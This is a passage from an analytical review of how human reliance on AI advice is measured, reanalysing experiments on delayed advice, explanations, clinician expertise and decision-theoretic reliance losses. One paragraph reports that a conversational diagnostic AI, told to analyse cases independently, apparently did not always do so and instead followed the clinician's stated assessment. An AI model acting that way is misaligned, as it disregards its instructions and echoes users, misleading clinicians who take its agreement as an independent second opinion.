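In one experiment, 86 people completed 40 pairs without advice, 40 with advice from the start, and 40 with advice only if their first answer contradicted the AI's. The pairs rotated between the three conditions, so differences in difficulty should mostly cancel out. Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.12% of decisions with immediate advice to 0.9% with advice after disagreement. But in another 1.92% of decisions, the participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so no advice appeared and the answer stood.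 Including these, 2.82% of decisions matched a wrong prediction, more than with immediate advice.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts:

| | Advice from the start | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a wrong prediction | 73 of 258 (28%) | 97 of 258 (38%) |
| Matched it after seeing it | 73 | 31 |
| Matched it without seeing it | 0 | 66 |
| Rejected a correct prediction | 192 of 3,182 (6%) | 138 of 3,182 (4%) |
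| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Whether delayed advice reduced over-reliance depends on how the 66 matches in the third row are counted. They cannot be reliance, because these participants had already answered and saw no advice. But the 73 matches in the other column probably include about as many shared errors, which cannot be identified because those participants never gave a first answer. Excluding shared errors from only one condition makes the delayed advice look safer than it was.

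People made the AI's error on their own in 66 of 258 cases, which also provides a baseline for immediate advice. When they saw the AI's wrong prediction from the start, they made the same error in 73 of 258 cases. Unaided mistakes alone would therefore have produced about nine in ten of the apparent cases of over-reliance. This share is even larger than in the primary-care trial, which otherwise has very little in common with this study.

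The counts in Kokje and colleagues' study cast doubt on their conclusion that delaying advice reduces automation bias. After a disagreement, wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer 31 times, while immediate advice added only seven matches to the unaided baseline. Seven is a net figure, and immediate advice may have misled some people while making others look more carefully. Even so, these results don't show that participants resisted wrong advice better when it came later. A message that appears only when the AI disagrees may be harder to ignore than one that appears every time.

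Delayed advice had an advantage on the pairs that the AI got right. Participants switched to the correct answer in 200 of 338 disagreements, a RAIR of 0.59, and kept a correct answer in 161 of 192, an RSR of 0.84. These rates add up to 1.43, far above the knee radiologists' 1.07. Final accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's but did not differ significantly from accuracy with immediate advice.

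In another of the experiments, 80 participants could request advice, and they did so for 27% of pairs. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its prediction than when it appeared automatically. This difference can't be attributed to asking itself, because people presumably asked when they were unsure and would have been easier to persuade anyway. Overall accuracy was about the same as when advice was always visible.

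### The cost of asking first

Asking for a first judgment makes reliance easier to measure but may also change it. A person who has committed to an answer might defend it, and she might have thought harder about the case than if she had seen the system's answer first.

There is some evidence that thinking first protects people from bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. A teacher who has already worked out a plan and her reasons for it can compare the recommendation with them. The paper also describes the opposite risk, that people committed to a first plan will reject good advice, but the experiment did not measure which of these processes was at work.

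Advice that appears immediately can also anchor people's judgments. *Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, and suggested that seeing a diagnosis at the outset may have directed their attention to features that fitted it. If so, a procedure without a first judgment still anchors people, but to the AI's advice instead of their own initial answer.

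The evidence that people cling to their first answers is mostly indirect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. Higher confidence in the first answer was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75), even after adjusting for whether each answer was correct. This could happen because people defend their commitments or because they sensibly give more weight to answers they feel sure of. Only an experiment that varies whether people must answer first can separate the two explanations.

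Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment comes close to such a test, and it offers little support for the worry. When participants answered first, they kept 41% of their wrong answers after the AI correctly contradicted them, but they rejected fewer correct predictions overall than when they saw the AI's answer from the start. Participants who switched to a correct answer did not seem comfortable about it, though, as they were no more confident than participants who ended up making an error.

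With conversational AI, asking for the person's judgment first creates a further problem, because the answer can affect the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, one group of clinicians submitted their own assessment before the AI gave a second opinion. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's input, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. When the first judgment influences the advice, some of the agreement comes from the AI following the person, but a table of reliance patterns would show it as a coincidence between independent opinions. Researchers can avoid this by generating the advice before the person answers, or by withholding the answer from the system.

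The sequence may also differ from the work the experiment is meant to represent. The primary-care AI updated its suggestions throughout the consultation, so there was no single moment when a physician had formed a first judgment without the AI's influence. Stopping her every minute to ask for a diagnosis would have changed the consultation. A hospital whose software displays a diagnosis as soon as the scan opens therefore can't assume that its radiologists will have the same RAIR and RSR as radiologists who had to answer first.

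### Why initial agreement hides reliance

A first judgment is also only provisional. Suppose the radiologist finds no lesion on a knee scan but plans to check one more view. The AI then reports no lesion either, so she moves on. If the extra view would have revealed a lesion, the AI's agreement caused her to miss it. The pattern is 000, the same as if she had ignored the AI. RAIR and RSR exclude the case, and a count of changed answers treats it as showing no influence.

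Something similar can happen with correct answers. A radiologist who is right but hesitant might have abandoned her diagnosis if the AI had not confirmed it. The AI's influence would be useful in this case, but the case would be recorded as an ordinary 111.

Hidden reliance of this kind could be common simply because initial agreement is common. In the knee data, the radiologist and the AI initially agreed in about two-thirds of decisions. In the primary-care trial and the face-matching experiment, most matches with wrong advice were coincidental. The advice didn't cause those mistakes, but it may still have stopped people from discovering them.

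Agreement may also affect later decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people who have no information about an AI's performance may decide how much to rely on it by how often it agrees with them. If an AI shared a radiologist's blind spots, she would trust it partly because of errors they both made, which she would not recognize as errors. The effect would show up on a later scan, when she gives up a correct answer because the AI has always seemed reliable.

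Showing advice only after disagreement does not entirely avoid the problem. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the AI's prediction would appear only if it contradicted their answer, so when no prediction appeared, participants could infer that the AI agreed. They could not revise an answer at that point, but they may have been less careful with their first answers because they expected the AI to catch mistakes. Comparing those first answers with the answers in the block without advice would test this.

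### Do the influence measures solve the problem?

In *Under what influence*, Campagner and colleagues propose measures of influence to go beyond agreement and reliance. They define influence broadly enough to include a change in how confident someone feels. They apply the measures to the knee, ECG, spinal X-ray and endoscopy studies, which they describe as involving 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. (The groups they list add up to 314.)

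The simplest of the new measures is the Influence Index:

Influence Index = A(final decision, AI advice) − A(first judgment, AI advice)

Here A is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Subtracting the agreement that existed before the advice is a clear improvement on the simple agreement rate. The knee and spinal X-ray studies had almost the same final agreement, but their Influence Indexes were 0.00 and 0.27.

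The knee value is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Campagner and colleagues also calculated the index for 12 overlapping subgroups of the knee radiologists, and it was positive in every one, ranging from 0.03 to 0.18. In the published counts, 67 changes of answer moved towards the AI and 12 moved away, a net rise in agreement of 3.6 percentage points. If yes and no were about equally common, that rise would correspond to an index of roughly 0.07. The influence was small but probably not zero.

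The index measures how far the AI persuades people, whether or not that improves their decisions. Campagner and colleagues sometimes interpret it as a sign of benefit, for example when they contrast the X-ray study's "substantial" improvement with the other studies. But the highest subgroup index in the four studies, 0.46, was for orthopaedists with low confidence, who changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better. Because an unchanged answer contributes equally to both terms of the subtraction, the index also cannot detect a radiologist who stopped checking when the AI agreed with her.

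Their measure of appropriate reliance tries to capture such cases through confidence. It gives credit for every 011, 101 and 001. A correct answer that the AI shared (111) earns credit only if the person's confidence rose after the advice, and a wrong one (000) only if it fell. The total, divided by the number of decisions, is the score. "Appropriate influence" then compares this score, AR, with the score expected by chance:

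Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − AR) / (1 − expected AR)

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. The knee radiologists scored −0.59, which Campagner and colleagues attribute to the radiologists' habit of rejecting correct advice.

Using confidence is reasonable, since hidden reliance should make people more certain of errors they share with the AI, but the scoring rule is weak. A radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis, at 6 out of 6, cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so her decision counts against her. The same happens to anyone whose confidence is high but doesn't change. The chance model makes this worse by assuming that confidence always changes, rising half the time and falling half the time. On a six-point scale, many ratings will stay the same, and each of these pushes the score below "chance".

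The published results suggest that this happened. Campagner and colleagues used confidence ratings to group participants only in the knee and X-ray studies. The table compares their scores with scores calculated from the pattern counts by crediting exactly half of the unchanged shared answers, regardless of how the person's confidence changed.

| Study | Published appropriate reliance | Calculated with half credit | Published appropriate influence |
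|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.59 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.46 | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| ECG | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Endoscopy (three European datasets) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.05 |

For ECG and endoscopy, half credit reproduces the published scores to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that the calculation filled in missing or unused confidence ratings by assuming that half of them moved in the right direction. Actual ratings seem to have earned credit for only about a fifth of the shared answers in the knee study and a quarter in the X-ray study. These are the two studies that apparently used actual ratings, and the two with clearly negative scores, even though accuracy rose by nine points in the X-ray study.

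Most of the gap between the knee radiologists and the ECG readers would disappear if the same rule applied to both. The knee radiologists rejected a lot of correct advice, but their score of −0.59 is not good evidence that they relied on the AI less appropriately than chance would predict.

Better scoring, such as reporting separately how often confidence rose on shared errors, would help, but it would not show whether the person would have found the mistake without the AI's advice. That requires an experiment in which everyone answers first, and then a random half see the AI's advice while the others look again without it. Suppose people correct 10% of the errors they share with the AI when they look again without advice, but only 2% when they see that the AI agrees with them. The AI's agreement would then have prevented eight corrections per hundred shared errors, even though all eight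 decisions would be coded 000.

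## What experiments have found with these measures

Many published experiments compare RAIR, the share of the AI's corrections that people accept, with RSR, the share of correct first judgments that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong. The two rates add up to about 1 for someone who switches at random, so an intervention that improves judgment should raise the total.

### Do explanations help?

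Schemmer and colleagues ran the first test of RAIR and RSR in 2023 to see whether explanations help people decide which advice to follow. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some also saw a feature-based explanation, which highlights the parts of the review that most influenced the AI's answer. According to Casolin and colleagues, RAIR was higher with these explanations than without them, while RSR did not differ significantly.

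Designers of explanations hope for this result, in which people accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. But the experiment could have missed a small fall in RSR, because each participant had so few chances to resist wrong advice.

Casolin and colleagues tested whether the kind of explanation matters. Their 274 participants, mostly students and online workers, each identified the species of bird in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of every species. The AI was right on seven of the 12, about as often as people had been in pilot studies. One group saw only the AI's advice. A second also saw the regions of the photograph that had influenced the AI most, a third saw two similar photographs from its training data, and a fourth saw similar photographs with the important regions highlighted.

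| Shown with the advice | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 0.33 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Similar examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Examples with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.23 |

The group without explanations had the highest total. The group shown examples had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR than the group shown highlighted features. Participants within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 30 to 37 points for RAIR. The differences in the total are therefore too uncertain to show that explanations made participants' judgment worse, but there is no sign that they improved it.

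These results don't replicate Schemmer and colleagues' finding. RAIR was lower with highlighted features than with no explanation, though not significantly, and *AI Shall Have No Dominion* had found a negligible decline in medical studies. Casolin and colleagues suggest that explanations may work differently when people sort texts into two classes than when they choose among several labels for an image.

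On average, all four groups achieved complementarity, finishing more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers. When Casolin and colleagues split the participants by ability, those who had started below the AI's accuracy improved but did not clearly beat the AI. Those who had started at or above it beat the AI but, if they saw explanations, did not clearly improve on their own first answers. Only the stronger participants without explanations did both, and the evidence that they improved was weak (90% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.0 points). A group's average can therefore show complementarity even when most participants' own results do not.

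The second part of the experiment suggests that people did not simply misunderstand the explanations. Participants saw four new photographs without the AI's answers and had to work out those answers, using explanations if their group had them. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of good quality, people who saw examples identified its answer 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted features (margin of error 21 points). Yet being able to identify the AI's answer did not help them reject it when it was wrong. Two photographs of similar birds may make a wrong answer look reasonable.

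Designers can also show more of the AI's output instead of explaining it. In a May 2026 study of complementarity across diverse tasks, people checking an AI's output saw its top two answers. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, this helped on the 46 that the AI got right but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 that it got wrong, where people most needed an alternative.

### Does the choice of view change the conclusion?

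Casolin and colleagues listed the labels of the Traditional, Appropriateness and Dominance views side by side but calculated only RAIR and RSR, which belong to the Appropriateness view. Their published averages still give a good idea of what the results would have been under the other two views.

In the Traditional view, every correct final decision counts as appropriate reliance, so the overall share of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy. This share ranged only from 63.4% to 66.9% in the bird experiment, so a researcher using this view would probably report that explanations made little difference. Separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would show some of the trade-off between accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

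For the Dominance view, Casolin and colleagues treat a RAIR above 50% as a sign of positive dominance and an RSR below 50% as a sign of negative dominance. None of the four groups showed negative dominance, even though RSR was 16 percentage points lower with highlighted examples than with no explanation. A researcher who looked only at the 50% cut-off could miss the main drawback of the explanations.

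Casolin and colleagues consider the Dominance measures equivalent to RAIR and RSR because both sets would produce the same plot on suitable scales. The cut-offs are equivalent, but the values are not quite, because the Dominance formulas also depend on how many cases the person and system initially agreed on.

The choice of view therefore affects what a reader would think the explanations did. It matters less for deciding whether to use them, because none of the three views gives a reason to prefer them to plain advice.

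### When the AI's errors follow a pattern

In principle, an AI's mistakes should be easier to notice if it keeps making the same kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested this with 46 lay participants, who diagnosed fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of ten symptoms. Each participant judged 120 patients, half with advice from one AI and half with advice from another.

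The researchers had trained the first AI on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About nine in ten of the second AI's training cases were dengue, and this class imbalance made it diagnose dengue too often. On the same test data, the first AI was right 82% of the time and the second 73%. The researchers showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect answers from each AI, so participants did not experience this difference in accuracy.

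| | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced AI | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Unbalanced AI | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The paper suggests that some participants noticed the unbalanced AI's systematic errors and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. This could explain why RAIR fell and RSR rose, but not why their sum fell below 1. With the unbalanced AI, participants gave up a quarter of their correct answers when it contradicted them but accepted only 12% of its corrections. If these averages are taken at face value, participants would have done better by switching answers at random.

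The mix of patients may be part of the reason. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, yet the patients shown with the unbalanced AI included a disproportionate number of dengue cases. A participant who diagnosed influenza could therefore reasonably keep her answer when the AI diagnosed dengue, but if the patient did have dengue, that decision would lower her RAIR. Each AI was also shown with a different set of patients, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of biased advice from the effect of unusual cases.

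The paper also overstates its results for the balanced AI. It sets chance at 0.33 for each rate, presumably because there are three diseases, and calls the 20 participants who exceeded this on both rates "collaborative". But someone who switched to the AI's answer at random in half of all disagreements would score about 0.5 on both rates and also count as collaborative.

The experiment also examined base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, even though they had read that colds were much more common. They chose dengue less often than either.

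Advice from the balanced AI then reduced the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced AI raised those odds by more than half. Participants rejected most of the unbalanced AI's corrections, but this increase suggests they were still listening to it.

The most important result for concordance frameworks is that participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the unbalanced AI's advice, as they worked through its cases. A first judgment is supposed to show what a person would decide without the AI. If a participant has picked up the AI's bias from earlier cases, her first answer will often match its wrong advice, and the pattern will be 000. RAIR and RSR then leave the case out, even though the AI influenced her decision.

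This part of the analysis was exploratory. The statistical model also appears to treat every decision as independent, although 46 people made thousands of them, so it probably overstates how certain the trend is. Researchers running long experiments should still check whether first judgments drift towards the AI's answers.

### Do experts judge advice better?

People who know a subject well should be better at recognising bad advice about it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 images,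 and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

Küper and colleagues published the counts for all eight reliance patterns, and the total of 5,352 matches 223 dermatologists and 24 images exactly.

| Pattern | Decisions | Pattern | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 543 | 100 | 82 |
| 001 | 3 | 101 | 487 |
| 010 | 1,245 | 110 | 6 |
| 011 | 139 | 111 | 2,847 |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% with the AI's advice, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%. Correct advice raised accuracy by three percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by seven, so they gained overall only because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

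The dermatologists accepted 139 of the AI's 1,384 corrections, a RAIR of 10%, and kept 487 of the 569 correct answers that it contradicted, an RSR of 86%. Küper and colleagues describe this as high self-reliance and low AI reliance. But the two rates add up to only 0.96, because the dermatologists gave up a larger share of their correct answers when the AI was wrong (14%) than of their wrong answers when it was right (10%).

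If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from 0.92 to 0.99. The true interval is probably wider because the same dermatologists and images appear many times. The safer conclusion from these rates is that the dermatologists showed no ability to tell good advice from bad, rather than that they did worse than chance.

Küper and colleagues nonetheless report that participants relied more on correct advice than incorrect advice. They base this on weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the adviser's position as a share of the initial distance between them. This measure includes small movements that leave the diagnosis unchanged, and cases where the dermatologist and the AI already agreed. The difference was also very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

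The slider's scoring may also have lowered the total. Küper and colleagues counted every position from 41 to 60 as wrong for any lesion. Suppose a dermatologist correctly places a benign lesion at 35 and moves to 45 after wrong advice. Her pattern is 100, although she has only become less sure and has not called the lesion malignant. Suppose a colleague wrongly places the same lesion at 70 and moves to 55 after correct advice. His pattern is still 010, although he has moved further than she did and in the right direction.

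The images with wrong advice also seem to have been harder. The dermatologists' first judgments were right on 51% of these images, compared with 67% of the others. Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random instead of matching them for difficulty, and five images are too few for differences in difficulty to average out. The dermatologists may have been easier to mislead on these images because they were less sure of their own answers.

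The dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less, accepted fewer of its corrections and resisted more of its mistakes. But years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy, before or after the advice. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% among dermatologists with more than five years' experience, and from 63.5% to 64.3% among the rest. On this task, at least, the more experienced group's greater resistance does not seem to have come from greater skill.

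Dermatologists who said they trusted the system more showed the opposite pattern, with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. This would be expected if trust made people more willing to switch to the system's answer without helping them judge when to. Küper and colleagues state that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR, but their test statistics imply only about 6%. They appear to have reported a correlation of 0.24 as a percentage of variation.

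Confidence looks more useful. Dermatologists who were more confident in their first judgments tended to be more accurate and to have a higher RSR, but confidence was not significantly related to RAIR. Confident dermatologists were therefore harder to mislead but not clearly less open to correction. However, Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from the same slider position they used to score accuracy. An answer near the middle counted as both unsure and wrong, so some of the link between confidence and accuracy comes from the scoring.

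Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, found a similar reluctance to accept advice when they combined six of the seven clinical datasets. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians switched to its answer in 28% of cases and otherwise kept their own. They rejected wrong advice more often than they accepted it in all six settings, and did the same with correct advice in every setting except the spinal X-rays. The paper concludes that disuse is more common and more damaging than misuse, and the dermatologists' results support this.

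It is less clear that expertise is the cause. Without explanations, lay participants in the bird experiment also rejected an average of 59% of the AI's corrections. Küper and colleagues compare their dermatologists with members of the public who had matched artworks to art periods in an earlier experiment. The dermatologists accepted fewer corrections and resisted more mistakes, but the two groups also did very different tasks. A fair test would give experts and novices the same cases and advice.

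*Calibrating Reliance* found that appropriate reliance averaged only 0.28. The score uses the same confidence rule as *Under what influence*, so a case counts as a failure when a clinician is right, sees the AI agree and feels no more confident than before. The low average therefore doesn't mean that clinicians used the advice badly in nearly three-quarters of cases.

The ECG study's score depends heavily on this rule. Its readers score 0.17 in *Calibrating Reliance* but 0.52 in *Under what influence*, on what is supposed to be the same measure. Giving no credit for answers that the reader and the AI shared produces 0.17, and giving credit for half of them produces 0.52. The paper's analysis of confidence covers only five of the six studies, so the ECG study probably had no usable confidence ratings and the two papers filled the gap in different ways.

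Counting only the initial disagreements gives a very different result. In the published pattern counts, clinicians resolved between 49% and 58% of these disagreements correctly in five of the six datasets, and 86% in the spinal X-ray data. These figures are unimpressive, but they do not suggest that clinicians usually handled the advice badly.

### Can the results be combined?

With so many small and conflicting experiments, it would be useful to combine them. The results so far already differ widely:

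| Task | Share of advice that was right | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, no explanation | 50% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Birds, no explanation | 58% | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Diseases, balanced AI | 50% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Diseases, unbalanced AI | 50% | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Skin lesions | 79% | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The five RAIR values average about 0.30 but range from 0.10 to 0.55, so the average would be a poor guide to most of these results. To calculate RAIR, Küper and colleagues pooled all decisions, while Casolin and colleagues averaged each person's score. Casolin and colleagues also gave a score of 50% to anyone who had no relevant cases, which probably lowered their average RSR, since most participants' RSR was far above 50%.

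Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten used the Traditional view, ten the Appropriateness view and two the Dominance view. Twenty tested novices, usually online workers, so the studies of dermatologists and other clinicians are exceptions. In about 45% of the experiments, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

Of the 22 experiments in the review's list, 13 report a rate of over-reliance and ten report RAIR, but only two report both. Only one, a 2024 bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues, reports over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR. Most of the experiments that use the Traditional view therefore cannot be compared directly with those that use the Appropriateness view without the original data.

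Raees and Papangelis found that interventions influenced appropriate reliance positively in seven studies, negatively in five and with no explicit effect in six. They do not calculate an average effect, so the counts give a fair impression of how mixed the literature is but do not show that interventions help on balance.

The review's list of these effects does not match the tally, since it cites only five studies as positive. It also places two studies under two headings each. For one of them, it lists cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, as positive and example-based explanations as having no effect. The list omits nine of the 22 experiments, including Schemmer and colleagues' test of explanations.

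The negative entries are even harder to interpret, because several are circumstances that a designer usually cannot change, such as difficult tasks and participants' domain knowledge, rather than interventions. The logic experiment by He and colleagues appears under "self-assessment" as a negative result, even though the tutorial it tested had no significant effect overall. The entry presumably refers to the poor reliance of people who overestimated themselves.

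Even the positive entries combine studies of different things. Under "second opinion", the review includes a comparison of groups and individuals who used AI advice to assess whether defendants would reoffend. It also includes an experiment in which individuals received advice from a second source. A positive result for one is weak evidence for the other, because several people discussing a case can correct one another, while a person reading two opinions has to choose between them alone.

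Counting results also ignores their size and precision. A small study that narrowly misses statistical significance counts as "no effect", just like a large study that rules out any important difference. If many experiments are too small to measure RSR well, a count will show many apparent failures even if some of the interventions work.

*Calibrating Reliance* avoids some of these problems because all six of its studies asked for a first judgment and used the same measures. Their results still varied too much for the average to be very informative. For appropriate reliance, the I² statistic was 90%, which means that sampling error would explain only about a tenth of the variation between the studies.

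Those margins of error are probably too small. For the 21 ECG readers, the published interval is only 0.02 on either side of the estimate, while the formula Cabitza and colleagues describe, which uses the number of participants, would give about 0.32. The published interval is close to what you would get by treating all 840 ECG decisions as independent. Wider intervals would make the studies look less inconsistent but would also make the average less certain.

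The results in *Calibrating Reliance* indicate that the advice helped clinicians a little and that they rejected too much of it, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of both effects. It reports two averages for the tendency to reject correct advice. One implies that the odds of rejection were about 1.75 times the odds of acceptance, and the other implies that they were about twice the odds of acceptance. The paper gives the gain in accuracy as two percentage points in the summary and 3.5 in the results.

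Researchers can reasonably pool an intervention's effects across experiments that use the same measure and similar tasks. Comparing groups within each experiment removes some of the differences in the AI's accuracy and the participants' skill. The analysis should estimate effects on RAIR and RSR together, because if it pooled only over-reliance, any intervention that made people ignore the AI would look successful.

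Publishing the eight counts for every participant and condition would let anyone calculate whichever measure they needed. Even the combined counts are useful. Küper and colleagues did not add RAIR to RSR, but readers can use their table to check whether the dermatologists' high self-reliance reflected good judgment of the advice.

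## Judging reliance by outcomes or by the information the person had

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which of its answers were wrong. The researchers who scored their decisions had the reference answer for every image. They could therefore count a decision as over-reliance even if nothing the dermatologist saw or knew suggested that the advice was wrong. This possibility is the main objection to concordance frameworks.

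In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the person in 12 and neither in 8. Nothing about an individual case, including the evidence and her own confidence, helps the person guess who is right when they disagree. She knows only that the AI is right more often than she is.

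| What she does when they disagree | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her answer | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Follows the AI three times in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Always following the AI is her best strategy, but it gives her an RSR of 0, and all 20 of the AI's errors count as over-reliance in the broad sense. Tossing a coin lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points but brings her closer to the ideal corner of Schemmer and colleagues' square, where RAIR and RSR both equal 1.

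In the third row, someone who follows the AI three times in four makes 25 mistakes, and in 17 of them her final answer matches wrong advice. A researcher using the broad measures would conclude that over-reliance was her main problem, although she could improve only by relying on the AI more. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published research in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a team does better than the person but worse than the AI, the person seems to be relying on the AI too little, yet researchers using the usual definition often attribute most of the loss to accepting wrong advice.

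### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual standard "outcome-graded reliance" and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. By this standard, it could be inappropriate to consult the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also object that identical decisions can receive opposite grades. If two loan applications contain the same information and the AI recommends both, but only one borrower repays, the lender's reliance counts as appropriate only for the loan that was repaid.

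Their alternative, "strategy-graded reliance", means following the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person. That expectation depends on the information the person has. Someone who knows only the two average accuracies should always side with the more accurate party, as in the example above, and so can't achieve complementarity. Someone who can recognise unusual cases can do better, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's advice can also be informative. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a radiologist could accept its positive findings and concentrate on checking its negative ones.

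Fok and Weld also point out that people whose reliance is perfect when graded by outcomes can still differ widely in accuracy. They imagine two people classifying images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can tell exactly when it is right. The person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI, and the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Fok and Weld would prefer that researchers use the strategy-graded standard or drop the term "appropriate reliance".

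Judging reliance by the information the person had keeps luck from affecting the assessment, but someone has to specify what the person could have expected, which is much harder than checking whether an answer was right.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that their final decision matches the AI's answer when their first judgment did not. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the likelier one. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this decision-maker would, and under-reliance means following it less often. Both terms therefore describe a rate over many decisions rather than a single mistake.

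The calculation uses four scores, which are simply accuracies if every correct answer is worth the same:

- **Rational baseline (R∅):** the better of the person alone and the AI alone.
- **Rational benchmark (R):** the score of the rational decision-maker.
- **Mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ):** the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the actual person does.
- **Behavioural performance (B):** the actual person's score.

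The difference between R and R∅, written Δ, is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it to scale two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

To see how they differ, suppose that 24 of the 44 disagreements in the example involve sharp scans and 20 involve blurred ones. The AI is right on all the sharp scans, but on the blurred ones it is right 8 times and the radiologist 12 times. A rational radiologist would follow the AI on the sharp scans and keep her own answer on the blurred ones. Including the 48 cases in which both were right from the start, she would make 84 correct decisions out of 100.

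A real radiologist follows the AI in 34 disagreements, 19 on sharp scans and 15 on blurred ones, choosing at random within each kind. She can expect 76 correct decisions. If she had followed it equally often, but on all 24 sharp scans and only 10 blurred ones, she could have expected 82. She therefore loses two correct decisions by relying too often and six by relying on the wrong scans. Dividing by Δ, which is 4, gives a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 1.5. Learning to notice when a scan is blurred would help her much more than general warnings about the AI's errors.

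Even the rational radiologist has a RAIR of only 0.75, because she rejects eight correct recommendations on blurred scans. These rejections count as under-reliance in an outcome table. No one who has to decide without knowing the answer can therefore reach the table's maximum of 92 correct decisions.

In the original example, nothing distinguishes the cases, so R and R∅ are both 80%, Δ is 0, and neither loss is defined. The unscaled differences are still defined. The coin-tosser's B and Rᵐ are both 70%, so her whole ten-point loss comes from following the AI too rarely.

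### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. They charted the results without listing the values, so the findings are mostly about which quantities are larger.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to detect fake hotel reviews with several kinds of AI assistance. The AI alone did better than the participants in every condition. It also did better than they could have done if they had followed it just as often but on the best-chosen reviews. Even the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score. Participants therefore had almost no opportunity to achieve complementarity, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about how well people use advice.

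The same reanalysis found that telling participants the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them heat maps, and a similar reliance loss. This is puzzling, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and doesn't indicate which advice to reject. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants learned something from it about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, but this knowledge would more naturally change how often people follow the AI than which advice they reject.

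The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Teams achieved complementarity in all four conditions but gained only a small part of what was possible under the rational benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

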